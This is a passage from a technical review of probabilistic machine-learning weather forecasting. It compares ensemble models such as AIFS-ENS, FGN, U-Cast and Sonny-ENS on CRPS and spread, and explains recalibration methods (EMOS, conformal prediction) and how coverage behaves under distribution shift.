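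Lang and colleagues developed AIFS-CRPS at ECMWF. It forecasts in six-hour steps. For each member and step, the network receives separate random numbers at every point of an internal grid and uses them to rescale and shift its internal signals. This grid has 40,320 points in the version with a resolution of about 30 km. Training used two members for that version and four for a coarser one. It started with single steps and then used rollouts of up to 72 hours, so the network also learned from the spread that develops over several days.

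In tests from February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS improved on IFS ENS, ECMWF's physical ensemble, by 5% to 20% for most weather variables above the surface. Its members kept realistic fine detail throughout the forecast, whereas a version trained on squared error became increasingly smooth.

The model has since become operational as AIFS-ENS, with 50 members and a control forecast. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, reports improvements of up to 25% over the physical ensemble. The physical ensemble remains better for wind near the ground and some conditions high in the atmosphere. AIFS-ENS predicts traces of rain in deserts, and it underpredicted the extreme rainfall of Storm Hans in the Alps in April 2025 by more than the physical ensemble did.

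Unlike most neural ensembles in the earlier comparisons, AIFS-ENS has too much spread for a range of variables above the surface. Its members start from the same perturbed initial states as the physical ensemble, and ECMWF chose the size of these perturbations to suit the physical model's larger errors. Lang and Magnusson think this probably causes the excess spread, and in first tests by Lang and colleagues, changing the size of the perturbations made the ensemble more reliable.

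A second cause may be that perturbing the initial state at forecast time counts some uncertainty twice. During training, all members start from the same estimate of the current weather, so the learned noise already has to cover errors in that estimate. Lang and colleagues suggest that including the perturbations in training could help the model separate initial-state uncertainty from model uncertainty.

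### FGN: the same 32 random numbers everywhere

FGN, the Google DeepMind model, also trains on the fair CRPS with two members, but its noise has a different structure. At each six-hour step, a member receives a single list of 32 random numbers, which the network applies in the same way at every location. Alet and colleagues describe this as sampling the weights of the network,

$$\theta=\theta^*+\Delta\,\epsilon$$

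where $\theta^*$ holds the average weights, $\epsilon$ is the list of random numbers and $\Delta$ is a learned matrix that turns them into changes to the weights.

The fair CRPS scores each location separately, so the loss does not require a realistic map. But for a given input, FGN's 87 million outputs can vary in only 32 independent ways, which is far too few to give every location its own noise. If the position of a front is uncertain, for example, the network can produce the right spread at hundreds of grid points by using one random number to move the whole front east or west. Alet and colleagues offer this kind of explanation as an intuition and do not claim that this limit guarantees realistic maps.

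FGN's regional results suggest that its spatial correlations are at least roughly right. Its CRPS was 8.7% better than that of GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, for averages over regions between 120 and 3,828 km wide, and 7.5% better for regional maxima. Some of this improvement must come from better forecasts at individual locations, where FGN was 6.5% better, but a model with badly wrong spatial correlations would be unlikely to do so well on regional averages.

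The small number of random inputs may also cause the faint honeycomb patterns that appear in some FGN maps and follow the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that the noise constrains the output slightly too much.

Other researchers build spatial structure into the loss. *STIPP* (2026), which corrects forecasts for weather stations in the French Alps, tests both the energy score and the CRPS as training losses. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) applies the almost fair CRPS at two spatial scales. In *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues train an ocean model on the energy score of overlapping patches of three by three cells. They chose small patches because an energy score for the whole globe is insensitive to local errors and makes training unstable.

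FGN combines this learned noise with a deep ensemble of four networks. Alet and colleagues compare three versions of FGN with GenCast in an appendix.

| Version of FGN | Networks | Time step | Rollout training | Share of targets on which FGN was at least as good | Average improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 12 hours | No | 91% | 2.7% |
| Small | 1 | 12 hours | Yes | 99.8% | 4.0% |
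| Full | 4 | 6 hours | Yes | 99.9% | 6.5% |

A single network achieves most of the improvement. The last row of the ablation adds the ensemble but also changes the time step and roughly triples the size of each network, so pooling the four networks probably accounts for only part of the final 2.5 percentage points.

### GenCast and the diffusion alternative

GenCast is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise added to real weather maps. This trains it directly on the joint distribution of the whole map, but forecasting is slow because the network starts from pure noise and refines it over many passes into one possible state of the weather 12 hours later. FGN needs only one pass per time step, and it produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster despite being larger and taking twice as many time steps.

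Evidence on the spread of diffusion models is mixed. In global tests, GenCast, a diffusion model, is among the best-dispersed models. But *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) found that a diffusion version of the regional model HRRRCast was under-dispersed for many variables, while a version trained on the CRPS had a spread–skill ratio closer to 1. Even the CRPS version had too little spread for rain and radar reflectivity, so a good scoring rule does not ensure good calibration for rare, intense weather. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding denoising tasks to CRPS training, and its model still produces each member in one step.

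### U-Cast: dropout as the source of randomness

Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, replaced the injected noise with ordinary dropout. U-Cast is a U-Net with 895 million parameters that forecasts global weather in 12-hour steps on a grid of 1.5 degrees. Its training has three stages:

1. The network trains for 100 epochs on absolute error, which equals the CRPS of a single forecast. Dropout at a rate of 10% serves only to limit overfitting.
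2. It trains for another eight epochs on the fair CRPS of two members, which differ only in their dropout masks.
3. Three more copies repeat the second stage from the same pretrained network but with different random seeds. The final forecast pools all four.

Pretraining saves computation because the computationally intensive stage with two members is short. With the same total computation, a network trained on the CRPS from the start had a 3% higher CRPS than the pretrained one for temperature 12 hours ahead. In *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2025) similarly turned an existing point-forecasting network into an ensemble by injecting noise. This took less than 2% of the computation used for the original training, and the ensemble's spread–skill ratios approached 1.

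The table shows the CRPS of U-Cast and competing models for 2020. Geopotential is at 500 hPa, in m²/s², and wind is the west–east component near the ground, in m/s.

| Model | Geopotential: 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | Wind: 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Cast, one network | 20.3 | 55.2 | 256 | 0.349 | 0.61 | 1.55 |
| U-Cast, four networks | 19.6 | 53.5 | 253 | 0.345 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
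| GenCast | 20.2 | 54.3 | 254 | 0.332 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| IFS ENS | 22.4 | 58.3 | 262 | 0.406 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Averaged across all variables and lead times, the four-network version's CRPS was 5.0% lower than that of IFS ENS, and it was lower in 93% of cases. Its average advantage over GenCast was only 0.2%. Matching GenCast is still a strong result for such a simple method, because GenCast works on a much finer grid, which gives it an advantage in forecasting temperature near the ground.

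U-Cast does worse on calibration than on CRPS. A single network was more overconfident than the rival ensembles, especially one to seven days ahead. Pooling four networks raised the spread–skill ratio above 0.85 in nearly all cases. At a ratio of 0.85, a 90% interval from a normal distribution with the right mean would cover only about 84% of outcomes.

Cachay and colleagues also varied the source of randomness. Dropout rates of 5%, 10% and 15% gave CRPS values within 1% of each other, and the lowest rate gave the best-calibrated spread. One would expect the opposite if the dropout rate determined the spread.

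The linear unit from the section on dropout suggests why the dropout rate matters so little. A forecast of 100 has a standard deviation of about 10 if it is the sum of 11 equal contributions at a rate of 10%, or of five at a rate of 5%. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, training on the CRPS favours weights that give the forecast about the same spread, and such weights exist at either rate.

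When Cachay and colleagues replaced dropout with 32 injected random numbers, the spread generally improved, but the CRPS became significantly worse for forecasts one to seven days ahead. The test may have favoured dropout, because the network had been pretrained with it, whereas the layers that process the injected noise were new and trained for only eight epochs.

### Sonny-ENS: a smaller model with better calibration

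*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) applies a similar method to a transformer with 68.9 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of U-Cast's network. Dropout, again at a rate of 10%, is the only source of randomness within each network, with new masks at every 12-hour step. After pretraining and a short stage on the fair CRPS, three copies train further on rollouts of one to three days. Each copy contributes 17 members to an ensemble of 51. Training took 2.7 days in total on a single A40, an older data-centre GPU.

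The average spread–skill ratio over seven main variables and lead times of one to ten days was 0.99 in both test years, 2020 and 2022. For five variables above the surface, it stayed between 0.987 and 0.996 at every lead time. Cheon made all design decisions using 2019 data, so the result does not come from tuning on the test years. But the ratio is a global average, so the spread could still be wrong in some regions.

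Sonny-ENS was well calibrated, but it was not the most accurate model. Its CRPS for geopotential in 2020 was 21.6 at one day and 55.3 at three days, about the same as a single U-Cast network at three days but worse than U-Cast's pool of four at both lead times. In 2022, its CRPS was 8.3% lower than that of IFS ENS and 2.2% lower than that of the operational version of GenCast. FGN's CRPS was 6.3% lower than that of Sonny-ENS.

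The comparisons with operational systems favour Sonny-ENS because it starts from ERA5, a reanalysis that is not available in real time and that also serves as the truth for scoring. The operational systems start from a different estimate of the current weather. When Cheon started a smaller version of Sonny-ENS from an operational estimate, its one-day CRPS rose by 9–14%, although the difference was below 1.5% by day ten. GenCast shows the same effect. In 2020, the version that started from ERA5 had a CRPS 2.8% lower than that of Sonny-ENS, while the operational version's was higher. FGN achieved its lead despite starting from an operational estimate.

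Sonny-ENS also has too much fine detail in some fields. By day ten, its members had 31% more variability than ERA5 at the smallest scales of geopotential and wind. For the heatwave of July 2022, the forecast made five days earlier averaged 7.7 degrees above normal over England and northern France. The actual figure was 9.35 degrees, within the members' range of 4.1 to 12.1.

### Where the spread starts and where it grows

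Cheon also examined how random masks produce a plausible pattern of uncertainty. Cheon used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal signals into simpler features, to separate the activity of one Sonny-ENS network into 2,048 features. Cheon then ran eight dropout members from 121 dates in 2019 and measured how much the features varied between members after the first step. The variance was 3.8 times larger within 20 degrees of the equator than beyond 45 degrees latitude.

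Between 12 hours and three days into the forecasts, the spread in geopotential grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50 degrees north, but only 1.5 at the equator. Across the map, this growth had a correlation of 0.91 with the Eady growth rate, which uses the change of wind with height and the stability of the air to estimate how quickly storms can develop. Dropout therefore seems to supply small disturbances, which the network amplifies in the storm tracks much as the atmosphere does.

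Both maps have low values in the tropics and higher ones in the middle latitudes, so they would correlate even if the network had learned only the usual difference between those regions. Predicting departures from the usual spread on particular days is a harder test. For geopotential on day three, the initial spread explained 1.2% of the variation in these departures. Adding the Eady growth rate raised this to 1.6%, and also adding 100 of the autoencoder's features raised it to 4.6%. The analysis explains the spread's average geographic pattern much better than its day-to-day changes.

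### Was the training objective to blame?

Cachay and colleagues argue that dropout's reputation for overconfidence comes from training objectives that do not reward spread, rather than from dropout itself. Squared error penalises disagreement between masks and the CRPS rewards it, which supports much of this claim. The results also fit, since earlier weather networks with dropout had spread–skill ratios of 0.40 or less in the tests by Garg and colleagues, compared with 0.85 or more for U-Cast's pool and 0.99 for Sonny-ENS.

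However, these models differ in more than their loss. The earlier networks forecast three days ahead in one step, whereas U-Cast and Sonny-ENS take 12-hour steps, so small differences between members have time to grow. U-Cast and Sonny-ENS also pool several networks. A cleaner test would measure the spread of the same network, with the same dropout and rollout, before and after training on the CRPS. Cachay and colleagues do not include this test in their ablations.

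Factors other than the training objective also affect spread. Cachay and colleagues attribute U-Cast's remaining overconfidence to the parameters that its dropout masks share. Their test with injected noise used the same loss and gave better spread. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also matters. *Otter Weather* (2026) trained dropout ensembles with two optimisers and found that Muon, which U-Cast also uses, gave a better CRPS but worse spread than the more common AdamW.

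Shared parameters are a less convincing explanation given Sonny-ENS, whose masks also share parameters but whose spread is almost exactly right on average. Rollout training may account for this accurate spread. The loss scores members up to three days ahead, so training can correct a spread that grows too slowly, whereas U-Cast trains only on single steps.

Overfitting could also leave a network with too little spread, as it may have done in the Trondheim pollution tests, because training on the CRPS, too, fits the spread to the training errors. For example, in a linear regression with one parameter for every five observations, a spread that matches the training errors is about 18% too small for new outcomes at the same inputs.

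The claim therefore seems mostly right. Dropout can produce well-calibrated spread when the training rewards it, but changing the loss does not guarantee this.

### Does the learned spread still measure epistemic uncertainty?

In the Bayesian interpretation of MC dropout, the spread of predictions across masks represents uncertainty about the model. But the CRPS scores the ensemble only against outcomes, so training on it rewards spread that matches the total error, whether that error comes from missing inputs, chaotic weather or a poorly fitted model.

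In the earlier example, a unit estimates a constant from readings with a noise standard deviation of 10. If the unit uses dropout and is trained on the CRPS, it should learn a spread of about 10 whether it has 100 readings or 10,000, even though the uncertainty about the constant is ten times smaller with 10,000. Dropout trained this way is closer to a direct distributional output that produces samples than to the Bayesian method that Gal and Ghahramani described.

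The learned spread can still vary with the situation. A network can learn that forecasts are less certain near a developing storm, because its training data contain many such storms and the errors that followed. But training never fitted the spread to kinds of weather missing from the data, so there is no reason to expect it to increase by the right amount in those cases.

Pooling separately trained networks is therefore the only part of these systems that directly represents uncertainty about the model. FGN does this most fully, because each of its four networks starts from its own random weights. The networks in U-Cast and Sonny-ENS share their pretraining, so they share any pretraining errors that later training does not correct. This may be one reason pooling adds fairly little. It lowered U-Cast's CRPS for geopotential by about 3% at one and three days, and using one network instead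 of three made Sonny-ENS only 0.8% worse. A small difference between such closely related networks could mean that the data determine the forecast well, or that shared pretraining left little room for their forecasts to differ.

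## Coverage of leading weather models and correction after training

A good CRPS or spread–skill ratio does not guarantee correct coverage, so Asch and colleagues measured coverage directly for GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, and tested a way to correct it without retraining the models. NeuralGCM combines a physical simulation of the large-scale flow with learned components for the rest.

### Raw coverage five days ahead

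The main test used 90% intervals from forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation five days ahead, from 2022 to 2024. Forecasts were compared with the ERA5 reanalysis, except for NeuralGCM's precipitation forecasts, which were compared with satellite estimates. The last column of the table gives the expected coverage of a perfect ensemble of each size.

| Model | Members | Forecasts used | Coverage if perfect |
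|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 52–56 | Daily | 87% |
| AIFS-ENS | 25 | Twice a week | 83% |
| NeuralGCM | 51 | Every three days | 87% |

In most cases the raw intervals contained too few outcomes. GenCast's temperature intervals needed large corrections over the Andes and India, as did AIFS-ENS's temperature intervals over central Africa and NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals over the Sahara. GenCast's temperature coverage was better over the ocean than over land, while the opposite was true for NeuralGCM.

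Ensemble size could therefore account for about 7 percentage points of the shortfall for AIFS-ENS and 3 for the other two. The operational AIFS-ENS, which has 50 members, would lose only about 3 points. Most of the effect would disappear under an interpolation rule that places the quantile at level $p$ at position $(M+1)p$ among the $M$ sorted members. The 5% quantile of 25 members would then be at position 1.3, and with a perfect ensemble, the outcome would fall below it about 5% of the time. But each model has the same number of members everywhere, so ensemble size can't explain why coverage was worse in some regions than others.

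Some of GenCast's apparent overconfidence over the Andes and India is probably a disagreement between two estimates of the true weather. The forecasts came from the operational version of GenCast, which starts from ECMWF's operational estimate of the current weather, but they were scored against ERA5. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared the two datasets for 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The operational estimate was cooler over South Asia, and it resolves temperature differences in mountains that ERA5 smooths out. GenCast's land temperatures were well calibrated up to five days ahead when scored against the operational estimate. When scored against ERA5, GenCast lost most of its advantage over the physical ensemble in mountainous regions.

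### Choosing days because they were extreme

Asch and colleagues also computed coverage for just the days when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile of climatology for that place and date. They found lower coverage on these days for every model and concluded that the models do not correctly represent the likelihood of extremes. The drop alone does not show this, because a perfect forecast's coverage would also drop on these days.

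An outcome is the sum of a predicted part and a surprise. Very high outcomes tend to occur when the surprise is large and positive, so selecting days with very high outcomes also tends to select days on which the outcome was above the forecast interval. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this problem with a simulation in which the predicted part accounts for a third of the variance in outcomes. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals in that simulation and three variants. All four forecasters state the correct distribution given the information they have.

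| Share of variance predicted | All days | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None (climatology) | 90% | 0% |
| One third | 90% | 48% |
| Two thirds | 90% | 71% |
| Nine tenths | 90% | 84% |

The climatological interval ends at the 95th percentile, so it misses all the selected days. Coverage on extreme days therefore depends heavily on how predictable the weather is, even when calibration is perfect.

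Judging forecasts only on days with extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, an "extremist" forecaster added 2.5 to every forecast. Its average error over all cases was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the perfect forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

A fair test of extremes includes all days and compares how often a threshold was exceeded with how often the forecasts predicted it would be. Wessel and colleagues ran this test on three-day-ahead forecasts of heat over land in 2022. The ratio of observed to forecast exceedances was 0.94 to 0.96 for GenCast and stayed close to 1 for FGN, so both gave roughly the right probabilities. For ECMWF's physical ensemble, the ratio was 1.14 at the 90th percentile and 1.48 for record temperatures, so it forecast too few extremes. The test used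 only one variable in one year, but it is better evidence about GenCast's tails than the drop in coverage.

The three models' coverage on extreme days may still have been too low. One way to check would be to treat one ensemble member as the truth, compute coverage from the remaining members on days when that member was extreme, and compare the result with the real coverage.

### Rescaling the spread

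The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which DeepSTUQ used on its variance output. It multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one fitted number $s$. If the errors are normal, the best value satisfies

$$s^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If errors are typically twice the stated standard deviation, the scaling factor $s$ is 2. For an ensemble, the software can instead multiply each member's deviation from the ensemble mean by $s$, so each member is still a complete map.

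A single factor cannot correct errors that differ by region. In the earlier example, the spread was half the typical error in the north of the country and twice the typical error in the south. With equal numbers of forecasts from each half, $s$ is 1.46. Scaling by $s$ would raise coverage of the 90% intervals in the north from 59% to 77%, but it would also widen the intervals in the south, which are already far too wide. It would not change any bias in the mean forecast.

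### Ensemble model output statistics

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) corrects the mean and the spread together. Weather services have used it for years on physical ensembles. For temperature, it replaces an ensemble that has mean $\bar x$ and variance $S^2$ with the normal distribution

$$\mathcal N\big(a+b\,\bar x,\;\; c+d\,S^2\big)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct the bias, $d$ rescales the spread, and $c$ adds a constant variance for errors that the spread does not reflect. Plain MC dropout lacks this kind of term. Modellers usually fit all four by minimising the CRPS over recent forecasts, separately for each place and lead time.

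Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 1, and the fitted coefficients are $a=0.5$, $b=1$, $c=1.5$ and $d=1.2$. The corrected mean is 20.5 and the corrected variance is 2.7. The 90% interval widens from between 18.4 and 21.6 degrees to between 17.8 and 23.2 degrees.

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, applied EMOS to operational wind forecasts from AIFS-ENS and ECMWF's physical ensemble. They compared the forecasts with measurements at 9,246 stations from September to November 2025. They used a normal distribution truncated at zero because wind speed cannot be negative. Both raw ensembles were strongly under-dispersed and had a worse CRPS than a forecast made from each station's latest 50 observations. This is probably partly because a station measures wind at one point, while a forecast describes a whole grid cell.

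After correction, both ensembles beat the station climatology up to day 11. Before correction, AIFS-ENS had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physical ensemble's. With EMOS, the difference was statistically significant only on the first four days and on day 15. The correction reduced the under-dispersion but did not remove it. Quantile regression gave flatter rank histograms than EMOS but a worse CRPS in the first few days.

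The distribution shape that EMOS assumes matters most in the tails. Wessel and colleagues found that EMOS improved the physical ensemble's CRPS for temperature by 14% three days ahead. But the corrected forecasts had too many heat records, whereas the uncorrected ones had too few, and the ratio of observed to forecast records fell from 1.48 to 0.72. They attribute the excess to the normal distribution giving too much probability to record heat.

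EMOS also needs past observations at each location. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) tests whether neural networks can correct ECMWF's forecasts at locations without them. When a forecast blends several models, the order of correction and blending also matters. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) fits EMOS to AIFS-ENS and to a physical ensemble before blending them, and also tests a correction after blending. The theorem by Gneiting and Ranjan gives a reason to correct after blending, since a blend of differing calibrated forecasts is too wide.

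### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals by counting past misses and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The split version, applied to a forecast interval from $l$ to $u$, works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ past forecasts that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score, $s_i=\max(l_i-y_i,\;y_i-u_i)$, which is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval. The score is negative if the outcome fell inside.
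3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses allowed.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

For an interval of 40 to 60 km/h, a speed of 63 scores 3 and a speed of 55 scores −5. With 99 past forecasts and a 90% target, the padding is the 90th smallest score. If the new case is statistically like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the padding. This is the same counting argument as for the rank histogram.

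The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the old and new cases does not depend on their order. Weather and traffic data violate this, because errors persist from day to day and change with the season. The guarantee also holds only on average over all possible cases, so too many misses in one kind of weather can be offset by few enough in another.

*Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a neural weather model for the Nordic region, with separate corrections for each variable, lead time and grid cell. For traffic, the step-by-step corrections in the journal version of DeepSTUQ by Qian and colleagues also come from a conformal procedure, which sets the factor $q$ in intervals of the form $\mu\pm q\sigma$. The errors therefore need not be normal, and the interval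 still widens where the network predicts more noise. *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series* (2026) replaces exchangeability with a conditional version suited to sensor networks. It reports a better balance between coverage and width than earlier conformal methods on traffic data.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

The adaptive version, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), keeps changing the padding as outcomes arrive. In the form that Asch and colleagues use to explain it, the interval issued at time $t$ is the raw one with padding $c_t$ at each end. The outcome is known after the lead time $\tau$, and the padding then changes to

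$$c_{t+\tau}=c_{t+\tau-1}+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and $\eta$ is the step size. For a 90% interval, $\alpha=0.1$, so a miss widens the padding by 0.9 steps and a hit narrows it by 0.1. Nine hits cancel one miss, and the padding stops drifting only when misses make up 10% of the forecasts.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up $T$ updates. All the intermediate paddings cancel, which leaves

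$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{c_{T+\tau}-c_\tau}{\eta\,T}$$

If the step size is 0.1 degrees and the padding has grown by 2 degrees over 1,000 forecasts, the share of misses was 12%, which is 2/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, above the 10% target.

The padding stays bounded if the outcome and the raw interval always lie within some range of width $b$. Once the padding exceeds $b$, the interval contains every possible value, so each forecast is a hit and the padding shrinks. Once it falls below $-b$, the interval is empty, so each forecast is a miss and the padding grows. The delay $\tau$ lets the padding overshoot these limits by a few steps at most. The numerator therefore stays bounded as $T$ increases, and the share of misses converges to $\alpha$.

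The proof assumes nothing about the weather or the quality of the model. As *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes, the guarantee depends only on how the procedure responds to hits and misses. This makes the guarantee robust but also limited, because useless intervals can have the right coverage too.

In particular, the guarantee does not apply to a given day, season or type of weather. Asch and colleagues state that it does not cover extremes either. If each grid point has its own padding, the guarantee does hold at every point in the long run, but that can take years. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès derive bounds for shorter periods. Their earlier bounds for such periods required a known rate of change and a model that is never refitted.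 They say one cannot reasonably expect these conditions in practice.

### The corrected forecasts

The version used on the weather models adjusts a probability level, $\alpha_t$, rather than adjusting the padding directly. For each grid point, variable and lead time, the software keeps the latest year of scores and uses their $1-\alpha_t$ quantile as the padding. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. The same step size then works both where temperature varies a lot and where it hardly varies.

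On its own, the guarantee would be weak over a test of this length. Because $\alpha_t$ stays roughly between 0 and 1, the guarantee allows the share of misses at a grid point to differ from its target by up to about 8 percentage points after GenCast's roughly 1,100 daily forecasts, and by up to about 29 points after AIFS-ENS's roughly 310.

The actual results were far better, with average coverage almost exactly on target for all three models, at many interval levels and lead times from 1 to 15 days. It took only days to come within 1 percentage point of the target and about a month to come within 0.1 points. Updates of 0.001 and 0.009 are too small to correct coverage that quickly, so most of the initial correction must have come from the 2021 scores, which are used much as in split conformal prediction.

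EMOS also generally improved coverage, but less reliably. It could probably do better with more data, because it used only the most recent 30 days, while the conformal method used a year. If these are calendar days, only eight or nine AIFS-ENS forecasts were available to fit the four temperature coefficients at each grid point. Kocsis and Baran had daily forecasts and still found that a 30-day window gave unstable results beyond day ten, so they used 60 days.

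The conformal correction generally moved the spread–skill ratio closer to 1. It left the CRPS almost unchanged, as expected, because the CRPS depends only weakly on spread. The corrected intervals are better calibrated, but the forecasts contain little new information about the weather.

The padding is the same at both ends, so it cannot remove a bias. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree and the forecast is on average 1 degree too cold. A 90% interval must then be 4.6 degrees wide instead of 3.3, and nearly all the observations outside it are still above its upper end. Asch and colleagues suggest correcting the two ends separately. *Km-scale dynamical downscaling through conformalized latent diffusion models* (2025) does this at each grid point for a diffusion model that adds fine detail to coarse temperature and wind maps.

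Precipitation is further complicated by days that are certain to be dry, when the correct interval is 0 to 0 and always contains the outcome. If 70% of days in a place are like this and the intervals for the other days have 90% coverage, total coverage is 97%. A procedure that aims for 90% overall would narrow the intervals until they contained only 67% of outcomes on the uncertain days. NeuralGCM's corrected forecasts still had extra coverage over Antarctica for a related reason. The intervals there were often already 0 to 0 and could not be narrowed further, because the software does not issue empty intervals.

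On days when the observed value was above the 95th percentile, the correction raised coverage for temperature but only marginally for precipitation, and coverage stayed below 90% for both. Aiming for 90% on these days would be a mistake, because they are selected by their outcomes and even a perfectly calibrated forecast would cover less than 90% of them. Coverage could reach 90% only if the forecasts became more accurate or overstated the chance of extremes.

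### Joint forecasts remain uncorrected

None of the location-by-location corrections accounts for how errors at different places depend on each other. If 100 rain gauges each have an interval with exactly 90% coverage, the chance that all 100 outcomes fall inside their intervals is 90% when they always fall inside or outside together, and 0.003% when they are independent. Coverage at each gauge is the same in both cases, so counting hits and misses separately for each gauge cannot distinguish them.

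In the earlier catchment, the 90% interval for average rainfall covered the truth only 18% of the time, but adaptive conformal prediction would change almost nothing there because each gauge already has the right coverage.

It can also discard correlations that the raw ensemble had right. The output is a set of intervals for each place, with no members linking the places. Asch and colleagues acknowledge this and point to methods that restore the links. One of these, ensemble copula coupling, assigns the corrected values at each place to the members in their original rank order. Suppose three members predict 10, 20 and 30 mm at one gauge and 4, 8 and 12 mm at another, and the correction widens these to 2, 20 and 46 mm at the first and 0, 8 and 18 mm at the second. Keeping the order gives combined totals of 2, 28 and 64 mm. Pairing the highest value at each gauge with the lowest at the other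 would give 20, 28 and 46 mm, losing the 64 mm total.

This method preserves the ensemble's correlations, including wrong ones, and the coverage guarantee does not extend to the totals. If the user needs one particular quantity, such as the total rainfall over a catchment, it is simpler to compute it from each raw member and apply the conformal correction to that quantity. The long-run coverage guarantee then applies to the catchment total.

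## What happens when conditions change

Recalibration is fitted to past errors, so it works only while future errors resemble them. The same limit applies to noise terms and to spread learned with a scoring rule. Under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, its intervals would ideally widen as much as its errors grow. In most tests they widen too little, and in some they hardly widen at all.

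### Four kinds of shift

Shifts differ in how much they change the inputs, which determines whether a model has any sign of them:

- **New inputs:** the mix of situations changes, but each situation develops as before. A wet winter has more rainy days than the training years, for example.
- **A changed relation:** the same recent history now leads to a different future, as when a pandemic empties the trains or a new road diverts traffic.
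- **New places:** the model forecasts for a sensor or river basin that contributed no training data. The inputs may look ordinary, while something missing from them, such as the soil, changes the outcome.
- **Values beyond the training record:** a flood is larger than any in the data, so the model has to extrapolate.

Coverage can fall simply because the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover 93% of outcomes on dry days and 78% on wet days. If 80% of days are dry, overall coverage is 90%. In a season with 70% wet days, it falls to 82.5%, even though coverage on each type of day is unchanged.

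A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to handle, because all these methods compute their spread from the inputs. If this morning's traffic readings match those of an ordinary day last year, the network returns the same distribution it would have then, even if a new road opened overnight. Dropout masks and ensemble weights don't depend on the new road. Most forecasting models take recent outcomes as input, so the change usually appears in the inputs after a delay, and only then can the spread respond.

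No method can guarantee coverage outside the training record from past data alone. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) point out in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that the errors in a calibration set give no information about the errors in a region where the set has no data.

### Why the spread may not widen

As in the linear unit described earlier, the spread of Monte Carlo dropout predictions depends on the weights and the size of the signals, not on how familiar the conditions are. Unfamiliar conditions can therefore narrow the spread if they produce small signals.

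The networks in a deep ensemble can all make similar errors when they extrapolate. Far from the data, networks with ReLU units continue in straight lines. Suppose a river's flow is the square of the rainfall, in suitable units, and the training data stop at a rainfall of 1. Suppose also that three networks fit the data perfectly and then continue with slopes of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1.

| Rainfall | Actual flow | Three forecasts | Standard deviation between networks | Error of their mean |
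|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 | 0.16 | 4 |

The disagreement is correctly higher for the larger flood, which is the riskier forecast, but it is far too small in both cases. As rainfall increases from 2 to 3, the disagreement doubles while the error quadruples.

A variance output does not detect unfamiliar inputs, because it is a second prediction from the same network and, like the mean, is an extrapolation outside the training data. Many networks output the logarithm of the variance. If that logarithm falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the training data, the predicted standard deviation three units out is 22% of its value at the edge of the data. The logarithm could equally rise, but either way it is untested there. Quantile outputs have the same weakness, and split conformal prediction pads intervals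 by an amount calculated from familiar cases.

### Travel in Chicago before and during COVID-19

The most encouraging result comes from a severe shift in demand. *Uncertainty Quantification of Spatiotemporal Travel Demand with Probabilistic Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) forecasts demand in 15-minute intervals at 141 rail stations and for ridesharing in 59 census tracts. The networks trained on data from August 2019 to mid-February 2020. The test periods were two weeks in early March, the next two weeks under stay-at-home orders, and two weeks each in early summer and October. During the stay-at-home weeks, demand was about a tenth of its earlier level.

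The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for four outputs on the same type of graph network. The truncated normal rules out negative demand, the Laplace distribution has heavier tails, and the ensemble pools the five normal-output networks with the lowest validation loss.

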